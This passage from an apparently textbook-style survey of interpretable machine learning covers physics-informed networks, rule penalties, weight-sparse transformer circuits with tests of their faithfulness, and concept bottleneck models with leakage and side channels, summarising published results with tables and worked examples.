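F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) ≥ F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)

For the larger of two numbers, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1.

By the same argument, a network with a single input can only produce a curve that gets steeper. It therefore can't follow the Michaelis-Menten curve, which rises throughout but levels off toward Vmax. S-shaped units can level off. Another design divides increasing linear functions into groups, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these. With enough functions, it can approximate any continuous increasing function on a bounded region.

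Non-negative weights make a network slightly easier to read, because every path from an input affects the output in the same direction, so no effects cancel. The size of a weight in a ReLU network still means little, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number keeps the weights non-negative and leaves the network's output unchanged.

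### Penalising violations of a physical law

A penalty can express much richer knowledge than the direction of an effect. The general form is

cost = data error + λ·violation

where λ sets how much a violation counts. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, uses a differential equation as the law. In the hybrid models of the previous section, a network supplied one missing term of an equation. In a PINN, the network supplies the whole solution, and the equation appears only in the cost.

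Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested PINNs on simple equations with known solutions. One was the convection equation, which describes a shape that moves at speed β without changing:

∂u/∂t + β·∂u/∂x = 0

If the shape starts as sin x, the solution is u = sin(x − βt). The network takes a place x and a time t and returns its estimate û(x, t). Its cost is

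(1/N)·Σ(û(xᵢ, 0) − sin xᵢ)² + (1/M)·Σ(û(0, tⱼ) − û(2π, tⱼ))² + λ·(1/K)·Σ(∂û/∂t + β·∂û/∂x)²

The first term compares the network's output with the starting shape. The second penalizes any difference between the two ends of the line, and the third measures how far the output violates the equation at K chosen points. The computer can calculate the derivatives exactly from the weights. The method's main attraction is that training needs no examples of the solution at later times.

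Many wrong functions also satisfy the equation. For example, û = 0 has no slope in any direction, so it satisfies the equation exactly and fails only to match the starting shape. A network can fit the starting shape and then fade to zero, violating the equation only in a narrow band between the two.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that PINNs worked only when the coefficients were small, and they tried two remedies. The first was to train the network on a low speed β, then raise the speed in stages, each time continuing from the previous weights. The second was to divide time into short intervals and use the solution at the end of each interval as the starting condition for the next. They tested the second remedy on an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion at rate ν. The table shows the relative error, which would be 100% for a network that always outputs zero.

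| Problem | Standard training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | 75% | 1.0% (speed raised in stages) |
| Convection, β = 30 | 90% | 2.0% (speed raised in stages) |
| Convection, β = 40 | 96% | 5.3% (speed raised in stages) |
| Reaction and diffusion, ν = 2 | 51% | 1.2% (short intervals) |
| Reaction and diffusion, ν = 6 | 96% | 1.7% (short intervals) |

The remedies did not change the network's design, so the network could already represent the solutions, but training had failed to find them. Tuning λ did not solve the problem, because a small λ made training easier but let the network violate the law, and a large one made a low loss harder to reach.

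### Competing explanations for the failures

Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that the penalty makes the loss hard to minimise, so training gets stuck. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) instead attributed the problem to rounding, arguing that the 32-bit numbers most networks use are too imprecise for training to keep making progress. Switching to 64 bits (FP64) was enough to solve several standard test problems.

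Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, showed that 64 bits are not always enough. The successful runs had evaluated the equation at about 10,000 points. With only 144 points, a 64-bit network failed on the wave equation because it overfitted, satisfying the equation at those points but violating it between them. On the convection equation with 32 bits, the loss fell at the training points but stayed high at 10,000 fresh points.

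Their remedy adds a penalty on how steeply the violation of the law changes from point to point, so satisfying the law at one point while violating it nearby does little to lower the loss. The table compares Andersen and Matsubara's reported results for this penalty combined with 64-bit numbers against those for 64-bit numbers alone.

| Equation | Error, 64-bit only | Points | Error, 64-bit with the extra penalty | Points |
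|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 50 | 0.72% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
| Reaction | 5.0% | 10,403 | 0.003% | 456 |
| Wave | 0.81% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 444 |
| Allen-Cahn | 5.5% | 10,504 | 0.04% | 4,396 |

Overfitting and rounding error each explain some of the failures. On the Allen-Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp boundaries, a 32-bit network did as badly at the training points as at fresh ones, so it had not memorised them. Higher precision helped, which points to rounding error.

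Harder equations remain a problem. In *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning*, Morrow, Fu and colleagues (2026) simulated high-frequency sound in molten metal, giving the networks 136 known values of the solution as well as the equation. Five existing designs, including KANs, typically failed even with 64-bit numbers and a more sophisticated training algorithm, although a few runs did better. A network with one layer of units, each fed by a polynomial of the inputs, reduced the error to the order of 1%. On a vibrating beam, this design also needed 64-bit numbers and the more sophisticated algorithm. The study doesn't show whether Andersen and Matsubara's penalty would have made the other five designs work.

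The four equations in the table are easy for conventional numerical methods, and the solution for convection is a single sine wave. Success on them shows that earlier PINNs failed for avoidable reasons, but not that PINNs are a better way to solve such equations. Even a successful PINN satisfies the law only approximately. *Learning PDE Solvers with Physics and Data* (2026) notes that local violations can occur even when the average loss is low. Krishnapriyan and colleagues point out that a small violation of energy conservation can make a simulated system behave in ways that no real system could.

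### Penalties for breaking a rule

If-then rules can also enter the cost. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, did this for tabular data. Their penalty applies only to cases that meet the rule's condition A:

cost = data error + λ·1{A(x)}·penalty(x)

Here 1{A(x)} is 1 if the condition holds for case x and 0 otherwise. For example, the condition might be that the delay between an aircraft's braking systems exceeds a threshold, which makes a fault more likely. When the condition holds, the penalty is −log f(x), where f(x) is the network's predicted probability of a fault. The penalty is zero when f(x) is 1 and grows as f(x) falls.

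Another version of the penalty handles knowledge about direction. If an applicant's bank balance is low, lowering it further should raise the predicted risk. The computer makes a copy x̃ of the applicant with a lower balance and adds

max(f(x) − f(x̃) + δ, 0)

to the cost. This is zero if the risk rises by at least δ. Unlike non-negative weights, the penalty leaves the network free to represent any function, but it checks the rule only for the applicants in the training data and their altered copies. The trained network may break the rule for someone else.

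The largest test used records of 70,000 patients, half of whom had cardiovascular disease. Under the rules, risk rises sharply when systolic blood pressure is above 129.5, age is above 50, or body mass index is above 25. A second small network learned how much each rule should count. The full training set had about 7,000 patients, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with subsets of it.

| Training patients (approximate) | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
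|---|---|---|
| 7 | 56.6% | 68.6% |
| 35 | 62.9% | 69.1% |
| 175 | 70.2% | 71.5% |
| 700 | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 7,000 | 73.1% | 73.2% |

As with KBANN, the gain is large for tiny datasets and disappears as data accumulate. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the three rules would perform without a network. With seven patients, the rules may account for nearly all of the performance. On the aircraft data, the rule raised the share of difficult faults detected from 46.5% to 49%. The test set contained only 20 such faults, so the gain is half a fault on average.

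### Constrained behaviour and readable weights

Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, note that an established classification of methods for building in knowledge treats interpretability as a side effect. Penalties on a network's behaviour do little to make its parameters interpretable, even as a side effect. The loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) depends on the output and its derivatives, which are properties of the function the network computes. Reordering the hidden units changes neither, so the penalty can't favour one arrangement over another or give any particular weight a meaning.

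A number that appears in the law itself is an exception. If the speed β is unknown but there are some measurements of the wave, training can adjust β along with the weights. A physicist can read the result as a speed because β gets its meaning from the equation, as Km does. The network's thousands of weights remain as obscure as before.

The weight given to each of Zhang and colleagues' rules can easily be misread as a measure of the rule's importance. The training objective includes a term that keeps these weights close to values an expert chose in advance. Without that term, the rule with the smallest penalty gets the largest weight, even if it is not the most important.

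KBANN singles out one arrangement, because its builder decides which unit starts as the detector for TATAAT. But the usual loss function doesn't keep the unit in that role. If training raises the unit's bias from −22 to −18, five matching letters give a sum of 20 − 18 = 2, so the unit switches on when at least five of the six letters match, and its name still fits. But training could also strengthen some of the 222 weak links until the unit responded mainly to letters elsewhere in the sequence. The name would then be wrong, even though the network's answers might be just as good.

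Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, relied on the units' names when they extracted rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions" from trained KBANN networks. They assumed that training does not significantly change what the units mean, and wrote that examining the networks supported this, but gave no measurement. They also warned that the method did not suit networks with random starting weights.

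The original rules can mislead even when the names still apply. In the promoter task, the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted after training required minus-35 and minus-10 but no longer included conformation. Someone relying on the network's original diagram would have thought conformation was essential.

Builders can keep the units' names accurate during training in several ways. In *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991) trained a network to find the segments that cells cut out, and froze the units that only state definitions, such as "this letter is C or T". They also added hidden units because the rules lacked some necessary concepts. These units improved accuracy but had no names, so the researchers labelled each one by the stretch of DNA it was connected to.

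A gentler method than freezing penalises each weight w for moving away from its starting value w₀:

λ·Σ (w − w₀)²/(1 + (w − w₀)²)

The penalty on any one weight never exceeds λ, so a few weights can change a great deal if fitting the data requires it, while the rest stay close to the rules. This penalty does distinguish between arrangements of the units, because it depends on the weights themselves. Towell and Shavlik described it as a way to make trained networks easier to interpret but did not use it in their 1994 experiments.

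Training can also tie a hidden unit to a concept through examples of that concept. Beckh and colleagues describe concept whitening, a method for image networks that uses a separate set of pictures labelled with concepts such as "aeroplane" and "person". Training aligns each concept with its own direction in a hidden layer. The unit's label is then based on pictures that anyone can check, rather than on the unit's starting weights, as in KBANN.

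## Training networks in which most weights are zero

Forcing most of a network's weights to be zero requires no knowledge of the subject, whereas concept whitening needs labelled pictures for every concept and KBANN needs rules. The first section's example of two concepts stored in two units as (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) suggests why this might make a network easier to interpret. That arrangement takes four nonzero weights, while giving each concept its own unit takes two. Ordinary training doesn't favour either arrangement, but a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours the readable one. Zero weights also stay zero under the rescaling that makes the size of other weights meaningless.

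In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the network design behind current language models, under a limit that forced most weights to be zero.

### How a sparse transformer works

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of text) from the tokens before it. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is a channel. Its layers take turns adding to these channels. An MLP layer consists of ordinary hidden units, which work on one token at a time. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It computes a query q for the current token, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for that token and each one before it. Its output is an average of the values:

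output = Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)·vⱼ / Σⱼ e^(q·kⱼ)

Tokens whose keys match the query dominate this average. The queries, keys and values all come from the channels through trained weights.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code, starting with all weights free to be nonzero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept shrank over roughly the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. They also limited how many units could be active at once, usually to a quarter.

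The limit did not apply to one component, a full table that scores every possible next token from the current token alone. Its entries are easy to read, and it stores common token pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to.

### Finding the circuit for one task

Even a sparse model has far too many weights to read in full, so the team looked for the part responsible for one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that can do the task without the rest of the model. A node is a hidden unit, an attention channel, or a point where a layer takes input from a channel or adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

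The search, called pruning, leaves the model's weights alone and gives each node an on-off switch. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training text. The computer adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c·(number of nodes left on)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope for training to follow, so the computer substitutes the slope of an S-shaped curve. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

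A circuit is sufficient if it still does the task when every other node is frozen. Pruning selects for sufficiency, so a good score on this test is expected. The test of necessity is more independent of pruning. Freezing only the circuit's nodes, while the rest of the model kept running, caused performance on the task to collapse.

### A circuit that closes quotation marks

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. Gao and colleagues found a circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges that selects the right closing mark almost perfectly.

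Two hidden units in the first MLP layer respond to the opening quotation mark. One, a quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. The other, a classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 takes its keys from the detector and its values from the classifier. Its query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key.

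If q·k is 8 at the opening quote and 0 at 99 other tokens, the opening quote gets e⁸/(e⁸ + 99), or about 97%, of the weight in the average. The head's output is therefore close to the classifier's value at that token, and its sign determines the closing mark.

This description is slightly simplified. The query varies a little on ordinary code. Fixing it at a constant raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147. Some of the nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that the two units and two attention channels have.

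Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A channel detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far, and a second head switches on if the average is high enough. The average falls as the text gets longer, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40. If this description is right, the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close the list with two brackets. These results are better evidence for the description than the circuit's score on the task used to find it.

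Both circuits are favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple. Each task took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They understood only in outline the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

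### Circuit size, capability and cost

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on Python code. Comparing models with similar loss matters because a weaker model might have smaller circuits simply because it does less. Some of the difference follows directly from the sparsity constraint, because the team measures size mainly by the number of edges, and in a dense model nearly every pair of nodes that could have an edge does have one.

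When the team kept a model's total size fixed and set more of its weights to zero, its circuits got smaller but its predictions got worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and fewer connections per unit. The team had not managed to keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

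A bigger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The chips that train neural networks are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the efficiency of dense ones, but they hope for a fully readable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

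They also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer that translates activations in both directions. The loss included the translation error. It also penalized hybrids, which run the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, when their predictions differed from the dense model's.

To test the bridges, the team found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quote. They changed its value from double to single and used the bridges to make the matching change in the dense model, which then became much more likely to close with a single quote. A similar change had a weaker effect on a second task, predicting whether a line of code should end in a colon. The sparse model's channels therefore correspond to something that affects the dense model's output, but two examples can't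 show that both models go through the same steps.

Others have added sparsity to models after training, which takes much less compute. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cut the attention links between tokens to about 0.4% of the original number in models with up to 7 billion weights, without raising the loss. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced a dense weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones.

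### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

Pruning can go wrong because it is itself a kind of training. It sets thousands of switches that turn parts of the network on or off, and it may find a combination that produces the right answers by a method the full model never used. Earlier research found that switching off parts of an untrained network with random weights can give good results on image tasks.

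Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for this problem in two-layer models trained on short, simple stories. The original result largely held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, even when Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. Drori then ran four experiments comparing the circuits with the models they came from.

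A small, accurate circuit does not prove that a model has the corresponding behaviour. In one of the ordinary tasks, the model continues "when mia was at the park," with "she", or with "he" if the name is male. Drori changed the right answers to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones, a pattern no model would learn from stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size is still somewhat informative.

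On the real pronoun task, an attention head in the full model concentrates on the name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the same head averaged equally over all tokens. The circuit still gave the right answers because its remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. Anyone reading the circuit would miss the step in which the full model finds the name.

Some nodes played different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One node was negative on female names in the pruned circuit but positive on male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question. A third tracked the gender of the first name in a sentence in the pruned circuit but not in the full model.

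A pruned circuit can fail on new inputs that the full model handles. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

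Layer normalisation, which divides activations by their overall size, may be part of the explanation. Suppose many nodes each push the output slightly towards the right answer. Pruning removes most of them, but it also shrinks the activations, so the division magnifies the few pushes that remain. When Drori fixed the divisors at their values in the full model, circuits became much larger. They handled same-gender sentences better in one model and worse in another, so fixing the divisors does not solve the problem on its own.

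Unlike OpenAI, Drori set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later wrote that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post reported that setting nodes to zero generally gave larger circuits in their own team's experiments, and found the evidence that nodes change roles very clear. Another reply proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which of the discarded nodes to switch off. *Interpreting language model parameters*, a 2026 post on splitting dense models into components, also reports that adversarial tests seemed important for finding the parts that matter.

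Drori points out that the experiments count against pruning but leave open whether sparse training is useful. They most weaken the case for circuits supported only by a low loss on the pruning task. OpenAI's necessity test adds some support, but it shows only that the nodes matter, not that they play the role the circuit gives them. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it predicted errors in the full model. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fall short of a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, a node that supposedly doesn't matter should be replaceable by any activation it has during training, not only by its average.

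### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight's role can be understood without pruning the model. They looked for a short description of when the weight matters, across all the text the model handles. Their test removes one weight from the full model and leaves everything else in place, so the result depends on the weight's effect, not its size.

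The computer sets a weight in an MLP layer to zero and measures how much the model's prediction changes at every token. It then gives a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, the tokens that account for 90% of the total change, each with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model writes up to 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions. For example, one condition is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

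To score a condition f, the computer removes the weight everywhere and then restores it only where f is true. Let L₀ be the original loss, L₋ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss after this partial restoration. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L₋ − L₀)

The inverse is the recovery from restoring the weight only where f is false. A good condition has high recovery and a low inverse, so a condition's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A condition passes with a score of at least 0.75.

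Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404. Restoring it where the condition is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 75%. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3403, an inverse of 25%. The score is 0.75, so the condition just passes.

A condition that is always true would get a perfect score but be uninformative, so the test rejects any condition that holds for more than half of all tokens. A random condition that holds for exactly half would score about 0.5 and fail. The "import" or "from" condition had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0% for one weight in OpenAI's sparse model.

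A condition might also fit the text it came from by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim split their text into 12 parts. They used one part to write and choose the condition, another for a single check, and the remaining ten for a stricter check. To pass the stricter check, a weight's average score over the ten parts had to be at least 0.75 and reliably higher than a meaningless condition would score. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed.

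| Model | Same text | One unseen part | Ten unseen parts (robust rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. OpenAI's model was trained on Python code and Pythia-70m on a broad mixture of text, so some of the gap between them may come from the difference in training data.

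The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns, and the paper does not explain the difference. The conference version's abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one unseen part. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the absolute rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The robust rates are the safest to rely on because they discount lucky results.

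Weights with a large effect were easier to describe. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the robust test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of weights in a sparse model are interpretable. This is true, but we learn little from it about how the model works. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, then 99.15% of all weights count as interpretable, but 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained.

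Looking at single weights can still reveal more than looking at units. One unit in OpenAI's model responds mainly to numbers, but the label "detects numbers" omits the distinctions among its nine nonzero input weights. Each weight was assigned a separate condition, and these include conditions for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Some weights may fail only because the conditions are too simple. One weight in the quote circuit scored −0.98 when the condition could use only the current token, because the same mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the condition could also use up to eight previous tokens. Python functions of this kind still can't easily express anything that depends on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

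Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters. The condition for the "import" or "from" weight doesn't specify which next tokens the weight makes more likely, or how it combines with other weights to do so. An engineer could use the condition to predict where deleting the weight would change the model's output, but not what the new output would be.

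## Dividing the task among parts with known jobs

People who can't interpret a network's individual weights may still be able to understand what each of its parts does. In the hybrid predator-prey model, for instance, the small network's weights had no meaning to a reader, but its output represented a known missing term. The same approach works for photographs and text if the task has steps that people can name. A birdwatcher identifies a species by its bill and wings, and a radiologist grades arthritis by bone spurs and the gap between the bones. A designer can assign steps like these to separate parts of a network.

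### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns an input x, such as a photograph, into values for a list of named concepts, c = g(x). The second predicts the answer from those values alone, y = f(c). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) showed in *Concept Bottleneck Models* how to build one from an ordinary network by giving one layer a single unit per concept and adding a loss term that trains each unit to predict its concept's value. The training data must therefore include the correct concept values as well as the correct answers.

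In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the image, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts first work together after training. Sequential training instead trains f on g's outputs, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

answer error + λ·concept error

A small λ lets training distort the concepts if that improves the answers.

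One of the two tests used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and bill shape. For this test, f was a single layer with 22,400 weights, one for each pair of concept and species, and each weight shows how much the concept counts for or against the species. The other test used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Its f was a small network with three layers, so the weights can't be read this way. In both tests g was a large image network, and only its outputs corresponded to named concepts.

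Suppose a photograph shows a yellow-billed cuckoo, and the only serious alternative is a black-billed cuckoo. With invented weights for three concepts, f might compute these scores:

black-billed = 2·(brown wings) + 1·(white belly) − 2·(yellow bill)

yellow-billed = 2·(brown wings) + 1·(white belly) + 2·(yellow bill) − 2

The bill is in shadow, so g gives 0.9 for brown wings, 0.8 for white belly and only 0.3 for yellow bill. The scores are 2.0 and 1.2, and the model picks the wrong bird. A birdwatcher can see from the weights that only the bill separates the two species, and can set the value for yellow bill to 1. The scores become 0.6 and 2.6, so the model picks the right bird without retraining.

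The table shows how often the models chose the wrong species, how often they got a single bird concept wrong, and the typical error in the knee grade.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird concept | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where a sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the data. On the bird task it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, but it helped when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training and shuffled the scenery for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models.

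Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its f had been trained on true concept values. On the birds, the joint model was the most accurate bottleneck model without corrections, but corrections did not help it. Its f took raw scores instead of probabilities, so correcting a concept meant replacing its score with a somewhat arbitrary high or low one. A joint model that used probabilities responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%.

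The corrections in these tests came from the datasets' own labels, and no person took part. The bird labels describe the typical member of each species, so the results assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

### Leakage

Corrections can also fail because a concept's value contains information beyond what its name suggests. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of cats and dogs, which can't be told apart by whether they have fur and a tail. But joint training might lead g to output 0.95 for fur and 0.93 for tail when the picture shows a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Then f can identify the animal by checking which number is larger. The concept values and the answer both look right, but "it has fur and a tail" is not why the model chose "cat". If someone corrects both values to 1, the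 difference disappears and the model can no longer tell the animals apart.

This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines one form of it with mutual information I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A predicted concept ĉ leaks if it carries more information about the answer than the true concept c does:

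I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

In the other form, a predicted concept carries extra information about a different concept.

Leakage can occur even if g never trains on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and used "is a 4" and "is a 5" as the only concepts. The true value of both was always "no", so it contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. They first trained g on these concepts, then trained f to predict odd or even from g's outputs. f was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities from g varied slightly with the shape of the digit, and f could use that variation.

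Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found much stronger leakage in the knee task. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting the grade from a concept's true value alone gave a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models with a single concept unit had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten. A single unit labelled as a bone spur could therefore carry most of the information the model needed to grade the knee. Independent models had errors between 0.58 and 0.79, about the same as predicting from the true values.

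However, independent training doesn't guarantee that a concept's value comes from the right part of the picture. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" concept, the maps covered the whole bird for both joint and independent models. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit this kind of model.

An obvious remedy is to pass f only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues call these hard concepts. They also tried predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions for each new one. This lets g learn, for example, that an animal with scales has no fur. The table shows their results on the birds. Getting all 112 concepts right is a strict test, because one mistake counts as failure.

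| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Predicting hard (yes-or-no) concepts in sequence removed most of the accuracy gap, and the model kept improving as the researchers corrected its concepts. But even yes-or-no concepts can still carry unintended information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random, meaningless ones could capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

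### Side channels

The 112 bird concepts are enough to identify the species, but most lists of concepts leave something out. A side channel makes up for this by giving f some unnamed values z from the input as well:

y = f(c, z)

Havasi and colleagues trained bird models on parts of the concept list and added 100 unnamed yes-or-no units. These models were about as accurate as the leaky joint models, and corrections still worked. The user can average over the possible values of the unnamed units to get an answer based on the concepts alone.

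Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might also carry information about the named concepts, which would weaken the effect of a correction. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measured how much models depend on z. Their score is the share of cases in which the answer stays the same when z no longer depends on the input. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits, where the concepts completely determine the answer.

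Debot and Marra then added a penalty for any difference between the model's answers with and without the side channel. In one test, a model with a single layer of weights judged whether celebrities looked young in photographs. The penalty lowered its accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and many of the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as grey hair. Designers generally have to choose how much accuracy to give up.

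A simple f can make the model depend more on the side channel z. Suppose the answer is yes when exactly one of two concepts holds. A weighted sum of the two can't express this, for the same reason that an additive model can't reproduce a product. But training can put "the first but not the second" into one unnamed unit of the side channel and "the second but not the first" into another, and f then adds them. The model needs the side channel even though the list of concepts is complete, because f is limited to a weighted sum to keep it easy to read.

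Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having when the list of concepts is incomplete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent bottleneck model identified 47.61% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.31%, predicted the concepts almost as well, and responded better to corrections. Its training also penalized errors in the answer when all concepts have their true values, which pushes f to use the concepts. On average, 4.31 of this model's five largest weights for each species were also among the five largest in the independent model. The average overlap was 4.45 between two independent models trained from different random starts, and 2.01 when the larger model was trained without the extra penalty.

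These results show that a model with a side channel can still use its concepts, but the concepts may not explain its answers, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck can't fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing, and is less accurate. The larger model is clearly better for a birdwatcher who wants to correct mistakes, but a poor choice for someone who needs to be sure that the background didn't affect the answer.

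A low leakage score alone doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 for leakage about the answer, compared with 0.0523 for a plain bottleneck, because it predicted the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

### Neural module networks

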